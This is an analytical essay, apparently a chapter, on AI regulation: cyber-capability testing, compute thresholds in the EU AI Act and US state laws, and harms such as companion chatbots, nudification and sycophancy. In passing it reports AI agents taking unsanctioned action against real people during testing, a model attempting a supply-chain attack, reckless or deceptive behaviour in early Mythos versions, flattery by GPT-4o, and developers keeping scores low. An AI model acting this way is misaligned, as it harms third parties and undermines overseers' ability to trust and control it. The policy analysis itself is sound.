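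AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other differences from a real attack. No security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords and no internet connection.

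The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. The model's success rate on those graded "Hard" was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. An official who saw only AISI's result might think that GPT-6 Astra can break into anything, and the Elite score alone might suggest that nothing important had changed. The two tests measured different things. Breaking into a network means chaining many steps together, and a single overlooked weakness may be enough.

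Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a range that two models solve every time can still show which is faster or cheaper, but not how far their abilities extend. Testing therefore still depends on forecasts, because testers have to guess how capable the next models will be to build something hard enough to measure them.

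### What developers did with the results

Despite these gaps, tests found dangerous abilities in time for developers to act. Anthropic published its evaluation of Mythos Preview while limiting the model to a group of technology and security companies, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026). Anthropic gave the group, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their own code before similar models became widely available.

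OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level lower. After testing GPT-6 Astra, the company said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI then delayed public access.

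OpenAI's wording matters because a company that waits for proof of danger can be misled by a weak test, which may find nothing even when the model is dangerous. If the company instead takes precautions until it can rule the danger out, it has a reason to test thoroughly. But it may then restrict a harmless model for a long time, since no practical number of failed attempts to elicit an ability proves that the model lacks it.

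AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for vetted security users. AISI's test may not have prompted these changes, because OpenAI already had its own results and had been treating GPT-6 Astra as Critical since September. But the test gave outsiders independent support for the company's rating. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns other organisations that the risks they all face have changed.

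Testing can also cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. AISI has since changed its test environment's security. A rule that requires testing for dangerous abilities therefore also needs to cover where the testing takes place.

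Some problems appear only after people start giving a model real work. Anthropic added a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its own staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. Anthropic had been concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a short review. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic describes the final model as "greatly improved", though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour. Because the company kept the early versions in-house and monitored their use, it found problems the review had missed before customers could encounter them.

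## What happens when a law picks out dangerous models by a fixed number?

Anthropic chose to review Mythos Preview and to keep the early versions in-house. A law requiring such precautions has to specify which developers must take them, and officials cannot put every new model through months of expert testing to find out. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore used training compute as a stand-in for danger. If a model took more than a set number of operations to train, its developer has extra duties, whatever the model can do.

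### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Providers in the lower tier must, among other things, publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission's guidelines (2025) explain. This tier starts at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, according to the Commission's page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

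The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also assess and reduce that risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover, or order it to withdraw the model from the market, as *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, which Article 3 of the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Recital 111, which gives the lawmakers' reasons, this cumulative total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by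 a model), if they happen before deployment. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the threshold as an initial one.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. That argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. Providers may struggle to persuade the Commission, because they have to show that dangerous abilities are absent.

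The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria. They include compute, the size of the model and its training data, its test results, the tools it has access to and the number of people who use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

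### Ten times higher in America

The number in American state law is 10^26, ten times the European one. It came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then California had already tried to put the number into law with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected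 that the bill would apply strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but attaches very different duties to it. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they do about safety and to report serious incidents, so a harmless model that crosses the threshold burdens its developer much less than it would have under SB 1047. This addresses the complaint about burdens on basic uses, but not the one about dangerous small models.

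New York's RAISE Act is similar. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with two others.

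| Law | Compute line | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can designate models below the line | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | In effect since January 2026 |
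| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Two similar models on opposite sides

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for every token. Making a prediction takes two, because the network multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough to show whether most models fall above or below a threshold.

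Meta, which owns Facebook, has published the figures for its Llama models. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.3 70B followed in December 2024, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

The larger model used almost four times the European threshold of compute, and the smaller one used 63% of it. Both are below the American threshold. The smaller model was trained on the same amount of text with about a sixth of the compute.

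Their abilities are much closer. Meta reported that the 405B model scored 88.6% on MMLU and the 70B model scored 86.0%. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the smaller model did better, scoring 77.0% to the larger model's 73.8%. Meta credited improvements in the later stages of training, which can add much ability with little compute. EU law still presumes that the larger model has high-impact capabilities and makes no such presumption about the smaller one.

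A provider could also move the smaller model over the threshold without changing its design, by training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The extra text would probably improve the model somewhat, but a model's abilities don't change in any particular way at 10^25 FLOP.

### Strong models below the line

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. It built R1 from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The smaller number therefore goes into the formula, and with 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

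DeepSeek then trained the model further by rewarding correct answers, which took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3 had. The resulting model, R1, solved 79.8% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was then among the best models in the world. There was a good case that R1 had high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition, but its training compute was too low to trigger the presumption.

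DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models, a technique called distillation. It collected 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and fine-tuned other companies' models on them. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the same competition's problems, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

The European rules deal with distillation only in part. Recital 111 counts the operations used to generate synthetic training text, but these are few. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if Llama 3.1 405B wrote 10 billion tokens of training text for a smaller model, the smaller model's count would rise by about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of what it took to train Llama 3.3 70B. The recital does not mention the far larger computation used to train the model that wrote the text. Technology's Legal Edge reports that smaller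 variants of a large model still count as general-purpose models if the larger one did, but that concerns entry to the lower tier. A version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The law does not count compute that a model uses after release. Kolt and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o series and DeepSeek's R series gained new abilities when they could use more compute while answering, and compare this to the jumps seen earlier from larger training runs. AISI saw a similar effect when it let models use up to 50 million tokens on each cyber task. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 7 × 10^18 operations to write that many tokens, around a millionth of its training compute. Counting these operations would therefore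 barely move a model towards the legal threshold, even though they can change what it is able to do.

Better methods also let developers match earlier performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, abilities that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 now. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the reduction over three years could be anywhere from sixfold to 150-fold. Even a sixfold reduction would put a model with those abilities well below the European threshold.

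A separate threshold for specialised models partly addresses Newsom's point. Biden's order set one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The EU's annex also lists biological sequences among the things the Commission can consider. A separate threshold works for a danger that somebody has already identified, but lawmakers would need another for each new danger.

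### Small changes to a large model

Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because a company that modifies someone else's model starts with abilities that took far more compute than it will ever use. If the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training, the Commission's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model and hold it responsible for the modification. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

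In the insecure-code experiment, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples changed GPT-4o's answers on unrelated subjects. If each example had 400 tokens, fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. The threshold for making the company a provider under this rule is about two million times higher.

Thousands of businesses fine-tune models for narrow jobs, and the one-third rule is meant to avoid the absurdity of giving each of them all the original developer's duties. Compute is a reasonable way to decide who has made a substantially new model, but it is a very bad guide to whether a model behaves differently from the tested version.

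### Ordinary models above the line

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, even though better methods let some strong models stay below it. Kolt and colleagues estimate that training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. Kearns gives a faster rate for the period since the transformer appeared in 2017, with compute growing tenfold every 1.2 years. European lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. If either trend has continued, the largest training runs are now roughly 60 to 300 times as big as they were then.

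Llama 3.1 405B is one model that the threshold now covers for no obvious reason. It was impressive in 2024, but it failed about a quarter of the school competition problems in MATH, which are far easier than the FrontierMath problems that GPT-6 Astra can solve. Having "high-impact capabilities" means matching the most advanced models, and Llama 3.1 405B clearly does not match those of December 2026.

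In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Article 52 lets providers rebut the presumption only "exceptionally", wording that fits badly if a large share of the models above the threshold are no longer close to the most advanced.

Raising the threshold makes sense if the law targets models that are unusually capable for their time, but less so if it targets models that can do serious harm. The Act's definition compares a model with its rivals, but a model that can take over a weakly defended company network can still do so after a better one appears. If the Commission raised the threshold to follow the frontier, the older model's developer could lose its duties even though the model's abilities hadn't changed. The older model might be less of a worry by then,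 since defenders will have had time to prepare, but someone would have to check that because a compute threshold doesn't measure it.

### The case for counting operations

Most defenders of compute thresholds know that the thresholds have limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. They do not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a developer needs.

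A big advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can tell early whether a model will cross it. They have to book chips and electricity before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute the model will take. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act relies on this, since under its recitals, providers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. Tests of ability can't give that much notice, because they require a trained model. Early notice also suits the approach of Kolt and colleagues, who want regulators to be willing to act on incomplete information.

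Compute is also hard to fake. A large training run leaves chip orders, electricity bills and cloud invoices that an inspector can compare with the developer's figure. Ability scores are much easier to keep low. A company that wants its model to look harmless only has to limit the tokens the model can use or put little effort into getting a good result. Outsiders, though, can do little with the formula when a developer keeps its figures secret and no law requires it to disclose them.

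Kearns found that size predicted test scores so strongly that attempts to extract a model's general abilities from many benchmarks largely measured its size. This is good evidence for using scale to make a first guess about general ability. It is weaker evidence for using scale to predict any particular ability, since training loss is a poor guide to performance on many individual tasks, and it doesn't show whether a model will flatter its users or copy a teammate's cheating.

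Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to work even as a near-term policy. The examples of R1 and the two Llama models support this argument if the threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones. They count less against a threshold that only decides who must run tests and report the results to a regulator, because a false alarm then takes up some staff time at a large company.

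A missed model is more serious under either reading, because the threshold gives no protection against models it fails to catch. A compute threshold probably works best for abilities that no model has had before, since developers tend to reach these with their largest and most expensive projects. It works badly once an ability is known and other developers are learning to reproduce it cheaply. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is meant for such cases, but the Commission must first find out about the ability.

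### Choosing by company or by ability

Some of these problems come from attaching the duties to a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose attaching them to companies instead, chosen, for example, by their annual spending on AI research and development. The duties would then cover everything a company does, including small models and versions it never releases. Such a rule would have applied to the early versions of Mythos Preview.

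SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly choose by company, reserving their stricter duties for those with revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold spares universities and small firms from those duties. But revenue measures sales, which are a poor indicator of danger. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without having released a product. A threshold based on research spending would be better at covering such a company. Neither threshold would cover a small group that fine-tunes a downloaded model, and a law that covered every such group would lose most of the benefit of choosing by company.

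The other proposal is to measure abilities directly, which European law already allows. Under Article 51, officials can use benchmarks and other technical tools to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and a model above the compute figure is only presumed to have them. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the article by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that changes details without reopening the whole Act.

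A legal threshold based on a benchmark would still go out of date, perhaps faster than one based on compute. If a law had defined dangerous cyber ability as breaking into AISI's Zero Energy network, it would have missed every model until autumn 2026 and might soon cover most new ones. Developers can also train for a particular test, or stop just short of passing it.

Still, direct tests would have classified the models in this section better, grouping R1 with o1 and Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 405B. The most workable arrangement seems to be using compute or spending to decide who must test before release, and the test results to decide which safeguards are necessary. A regulator would also need the power to order tests of a model below the threshold if there are signs that it is unusually capable, such as a sudden rise in users or a good score on a public benchmark.

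### A threshold that nobody has moved

Article 51 of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission has written that it could change the value, add further thresholds, or do both.

Governments have been asking for a revised threshold since at least the summer of 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher one to lighten the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. Bertuzzi reported that by the following April it still had not committed to an update.

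In May 2026 the Council and the Parliament amended the Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They could have changed the number then, although the Commission had said it preferred to keep the two matters separate. The number is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

Part of the difficulty is that the procedures for adapting AI rules generally do not specify what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues, who note this, see some advantage in it, because a regulator with discretion can respond to developments that the drafters did not foresee. But the same discretion allows a regulator to do nothing. A fixed timetable, such as California's, would make that harder. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year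 whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that contains 10^26.

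## Which real harms have rules missed because nobody foresaw them?

The Commission left the European compute threshold in place even though it was easy to see that it was going out of date. Lawmakers may also miss a harm because they act too slowly, or because they know about it and choose to leave it alone. To show that unpredictable behaviour defeats regulation, one would need cases in which nobody could have named the harm when lawmakers wrote the rule.

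### A category missing from the AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, classified each AI system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had in mind. An annex listed high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The draft had no category for a model that could screen CVs, write poems and explain chemistry, because such a model had no single purpose.

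*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* traces this approach to older systems built for one kind of decision. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so one set of duties can cover them. Generative models raise much more varied problems. A children's story may contain unsuitable material, a legal draft may expose a client's secrets, and generated code may have security flaws. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size.

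But the drafters could have known about such models, because OpenAI had begun offering GPT-3 to software developers in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national governments, suggested an article under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought a company under the Act. France took over the chair in January 2022 and drafted duties for these systems instead. The governments agreed on a version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, and left the Commission to work out the details later.

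ChatGPT made the question urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose specific duties on the makers of "foundation models", its term for large models that other companies build on. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December 2023 compromise created the Act's two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, and those duties took effect in August 2025.

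The omission of general-purpose models from the EU AI Act's 2021 proposal is poor evidence that rules miss harms nobody foresaw. The drafters overlooked a kind of product that developers were already using, and lawmakers added the category before the Act applied to anyone. Poor foresight played some part, since few people in 2021 expected the public to take up chatbots so quickly, but it mainly affected how urgent the gap seemed. The delay is a better reason to criticize the Act, because more than four years passed between the proposal and the first duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers spent some of that time arguing over whether to have such duties at all.

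### Companion chatbots and children

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including friends and romantic partners. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families have since sued too. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026), a legal study of unreliable chatbot answers, cites a case that a Colorado family brought after their daughter's suicide.

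No American law dealt specifically with companion chatbots when the boy died. The federal law on children's online privacy protects only those under 13, and the EU's AI Act had not yet entered into force.

But the danger was already known. In February 2023, a year before his death, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' personal data, citing the lack of age checks and the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU had adopted in 2016 without companion chatbots in mind. A legislator who had read the Italian order could have required age checks, or a procedure for users who mention suicide, even though nobody could have predicted which conversation would endanger which child.

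American states acted later. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion services to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. The California law lets people sue over violations that injure them.

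On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this might amount to a total ban on minors using the products. His objection was reasonable, because passing tests cannot prove that a model will never do something. Unpredictability was therefore a problem for the stricter bill, but it does not explain why the simpler duties in SB 243 came 21 months after the boy's death.

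### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that a picture and a few words were enough to produce sexualised images of children. It cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based on a sample.

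Lawmakers had known about this use of AI for years. In 2019 an app called DeepNude caused an outcry by turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. By January 2026 several laws dealt with such images, but some of the most relevant provisions had not yet taken effect.

| Law | What it does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Makes very large platforms assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content | In force; the Commission opened an investigation into X |
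| EU AI Act | Requires labels on deepfakes | Labelling duty not yet in effect |
| EU directive on violence against women | Tells member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime | Member states had until June 2027 |
| Law of England and Wales on sharing | Makes sharing such images a crime | In force since January 2024 |
| Law of England and Wales on creation | Makes creating them a crime | Passed in June 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force |
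| US Take It Down Act | Makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them on request | Crime in force; removal duty began in May 2026 |

The law was clearest on images of children, because a 2011 EU directive already covered realistic sexual images of them. For adults, the provisions in force dealt mainly with people who shared such images and platforms that spread them. None of the laws in the table prohibited a company from offering a tool that makes them.

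The EU added that prohibition in 2026. The AI Act amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council introduced it in March 2026, and the Parliament proposed an equivalent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban took effect on 2 December.

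The AI Act's new ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban applies to tools made for this purpose and to systems sold without reasonable safety measures. The requirement for safety measures matters for a general chatbot such as Grok, whose developer could otherwise argue that it never intended the images.

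Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible the day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but 81 members of the European Parliament had already warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

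Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has, and argues that the DSA's duties on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. That seems right for X, a very large platform with duties already in force. The DSA gives regulators fewer duties to enforce against a small website that only undresses people in photos, so the new ban fills a real gap, though lawmakers could have filled it at any time after 2019.

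### Accurate answers that still mislead

A rule can also miss a harm because it measures a different one. Li and colleagues argue that regulators who respond to false chatbot answers by demanding accuracy overlook manipulation and misplaced trust, and may make both worse. They call this the accuracy paradox.

Part of their argument is that people check a chatbot's answers less as it becomes more reliable, and so catch fewer of the mistakes that remain. If a share e of its answers is wrong and users catch a share c of those, the share that misleads somebody is e × (1 − c). The numbers below are invented.

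| Wrong answers (e) | Mistakes that users catch (c) | Answers that mislead somebody |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% |

Reducing the share of wrong answers from 10% to 4% doubles the harm, because users' checking declines faster than the chatbot improves. But once only 1% of answers are wrong, users who check nothing are no worse off than the wary users of the first version, unless the remaining mistakes are more serious.

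*Accuracy paradox* offers mostly indirect evidence that real users relax this much. The evidence includes a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. This supports the claim that users relax as they trust AI more, but it does not show that the resulting harm outweighs the benefit of fewer mistakes.

A correct answer can also influence the reader. Li and colleagues describe a complaint that ChatGPT, during a conversation about sushi, recommended a nutrition programme with a working purchase link. An OpenAI engineer called the recommendation a hallucination, but a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with the product's name, price or link. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of cases when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. OpenAI's sycophantic update to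 GPT-4o is a better example of the harm, because a model's output can flatter people and encourage bad decisions without being false.

European law only partly covers these harms. The AI Act's accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, which leaves out most everyday uses of a chatbot. The GDPR gives people the right to have wrong data about them corrected, which works best when someone can find and change the record. The DSA restricts deceptive design in a platform's interface, but that does not clearly include the wording of a chatbot's answer.

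The AI Act also prohibits manipulation that causes significant harm. Li and colleagues read the word "purposefully" in the ban as requiring proof that somebody meant to manipulate. Their reading may be too narrow, because the ban also covers techniques that have "the effect" of distorting a person's behaviour. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban, and would exclude most flattery.

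Lawmakers had reason to set a high threshold, since ordinary advertising also steers people. But when the Commission drafted the ban in 2021, it probably did not imagine a product that would start flattering hundreds of millions of people without anyone intending it. Of the harms discussed here, this comes closest to one the drafters could not have foreseen.

### Splitting a system to escape a rule

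Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a regulator can identify the right harm and still write a rule that fails to prevent it, because firms reorganise in response to it.

Paz imagines a regulator that wants to prevent discrimination in hiring. It classifies automated hiring systems as high-risk and requires explanations, bias audits, documentation and human oversight. Firms then replace the single system with a chain of smaller parts: a model that filters applications, another that makes recommendations, a person who approves them and a later review. Each part falls below the high-risk threshold. Auditors examine the parts separately, but the discrimination comes from their combined effect. The person sees only the candidates the software has let through. Smaller firms cannot afford such arrangements and leave the market.

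A selection process can fail a fairness test that each of its stages passes. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a selection process deserves investigation if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of another's. Suppose that each of three stages passes 60% of men and 51% of women. The ratio at each stage is 0.85, which is above the threshold. But only 21.6% of men and 13.3% of women get through all three stages, a ratio of 0.61.

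The scenario is hypothetical, and Paz calls the pattern "repeatedly observed" but cites no case of it. The real AI Act would also be harder to escape than the imagined law, because it lists systems that filter job applications as high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as software that scores applicants usually does.

These European rules start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), so nobody can yet check how firms respond to them. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) list ways firms might sidestep the Act while obeying its wording. For example, a firm could put a person between the model and the decision, then argue that the system has no autonomy. They found little documentation of such behaviour by mid-2025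 and drew on other industries instead. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were stricter for passenger cars. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers switched to changing plants' genes with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not cover.

The closest evidence about AI comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only for tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer falls outside the law if human managers play the main part in the decision. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to audit it.

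*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. An employer with no published audit might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be breaking it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the low numbers are consistent with avoidance but do not prove it, and they do not show that anyone split a system into parts.

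Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above four-fifths. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers had withheld audits with lower ratios, because a lawyer may judge that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

During the city's consultation, civil society groups warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and the city did. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective". New York's experience supports Paz's point that a firm can satisfy a rule without reducing the harm, but the city had been warned about the loophole and made a political choice to keep it.

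### Harms that general law could reach

Older laws that do not mention AI already covered some of these harms. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could book a flight and claim a discount afterwards. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal relied on the ordinary principle that a company must take reasonable care over what it tells its customers.

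Discrimination and privacy law have been useful too. *Null Compliance* notes that the American employment regulator settled an age-discrimination case in 2023 over software that automatically screened out older applicants. Li and colleagues discuss a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed against OpenAI after ChatGPT invented a story that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. The GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate is general enough to cover such inventions, even if nobody foresaw them when it was written.

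In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI proceed, including claims for negligence and for a defective product. In January 2026, the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective.

Unpredictability can also weaken these ex post rules. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* points out that people are usually liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and that courts are reluctant to blame the maker of a general-purpose tool for what others do with it. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. But courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. That question is much easier to answer than which safeguard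 a legislator should choose in advance.

Compensation also depends on whether the company can pay. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, so families with unsettled claims may have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets.

A lawsuit also needs somebody who knows about the harm. The Air Canada passenger knew what the chatbot had told him and what it had cost him, but a woman rejected by a chain of hiring software may never find out that it favoured men. People do not sue or legislate over harms that nobody has noticed, so well-known cases cannot show that unforeseen harms are rare.

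## Which useful applications have rules obstructed?

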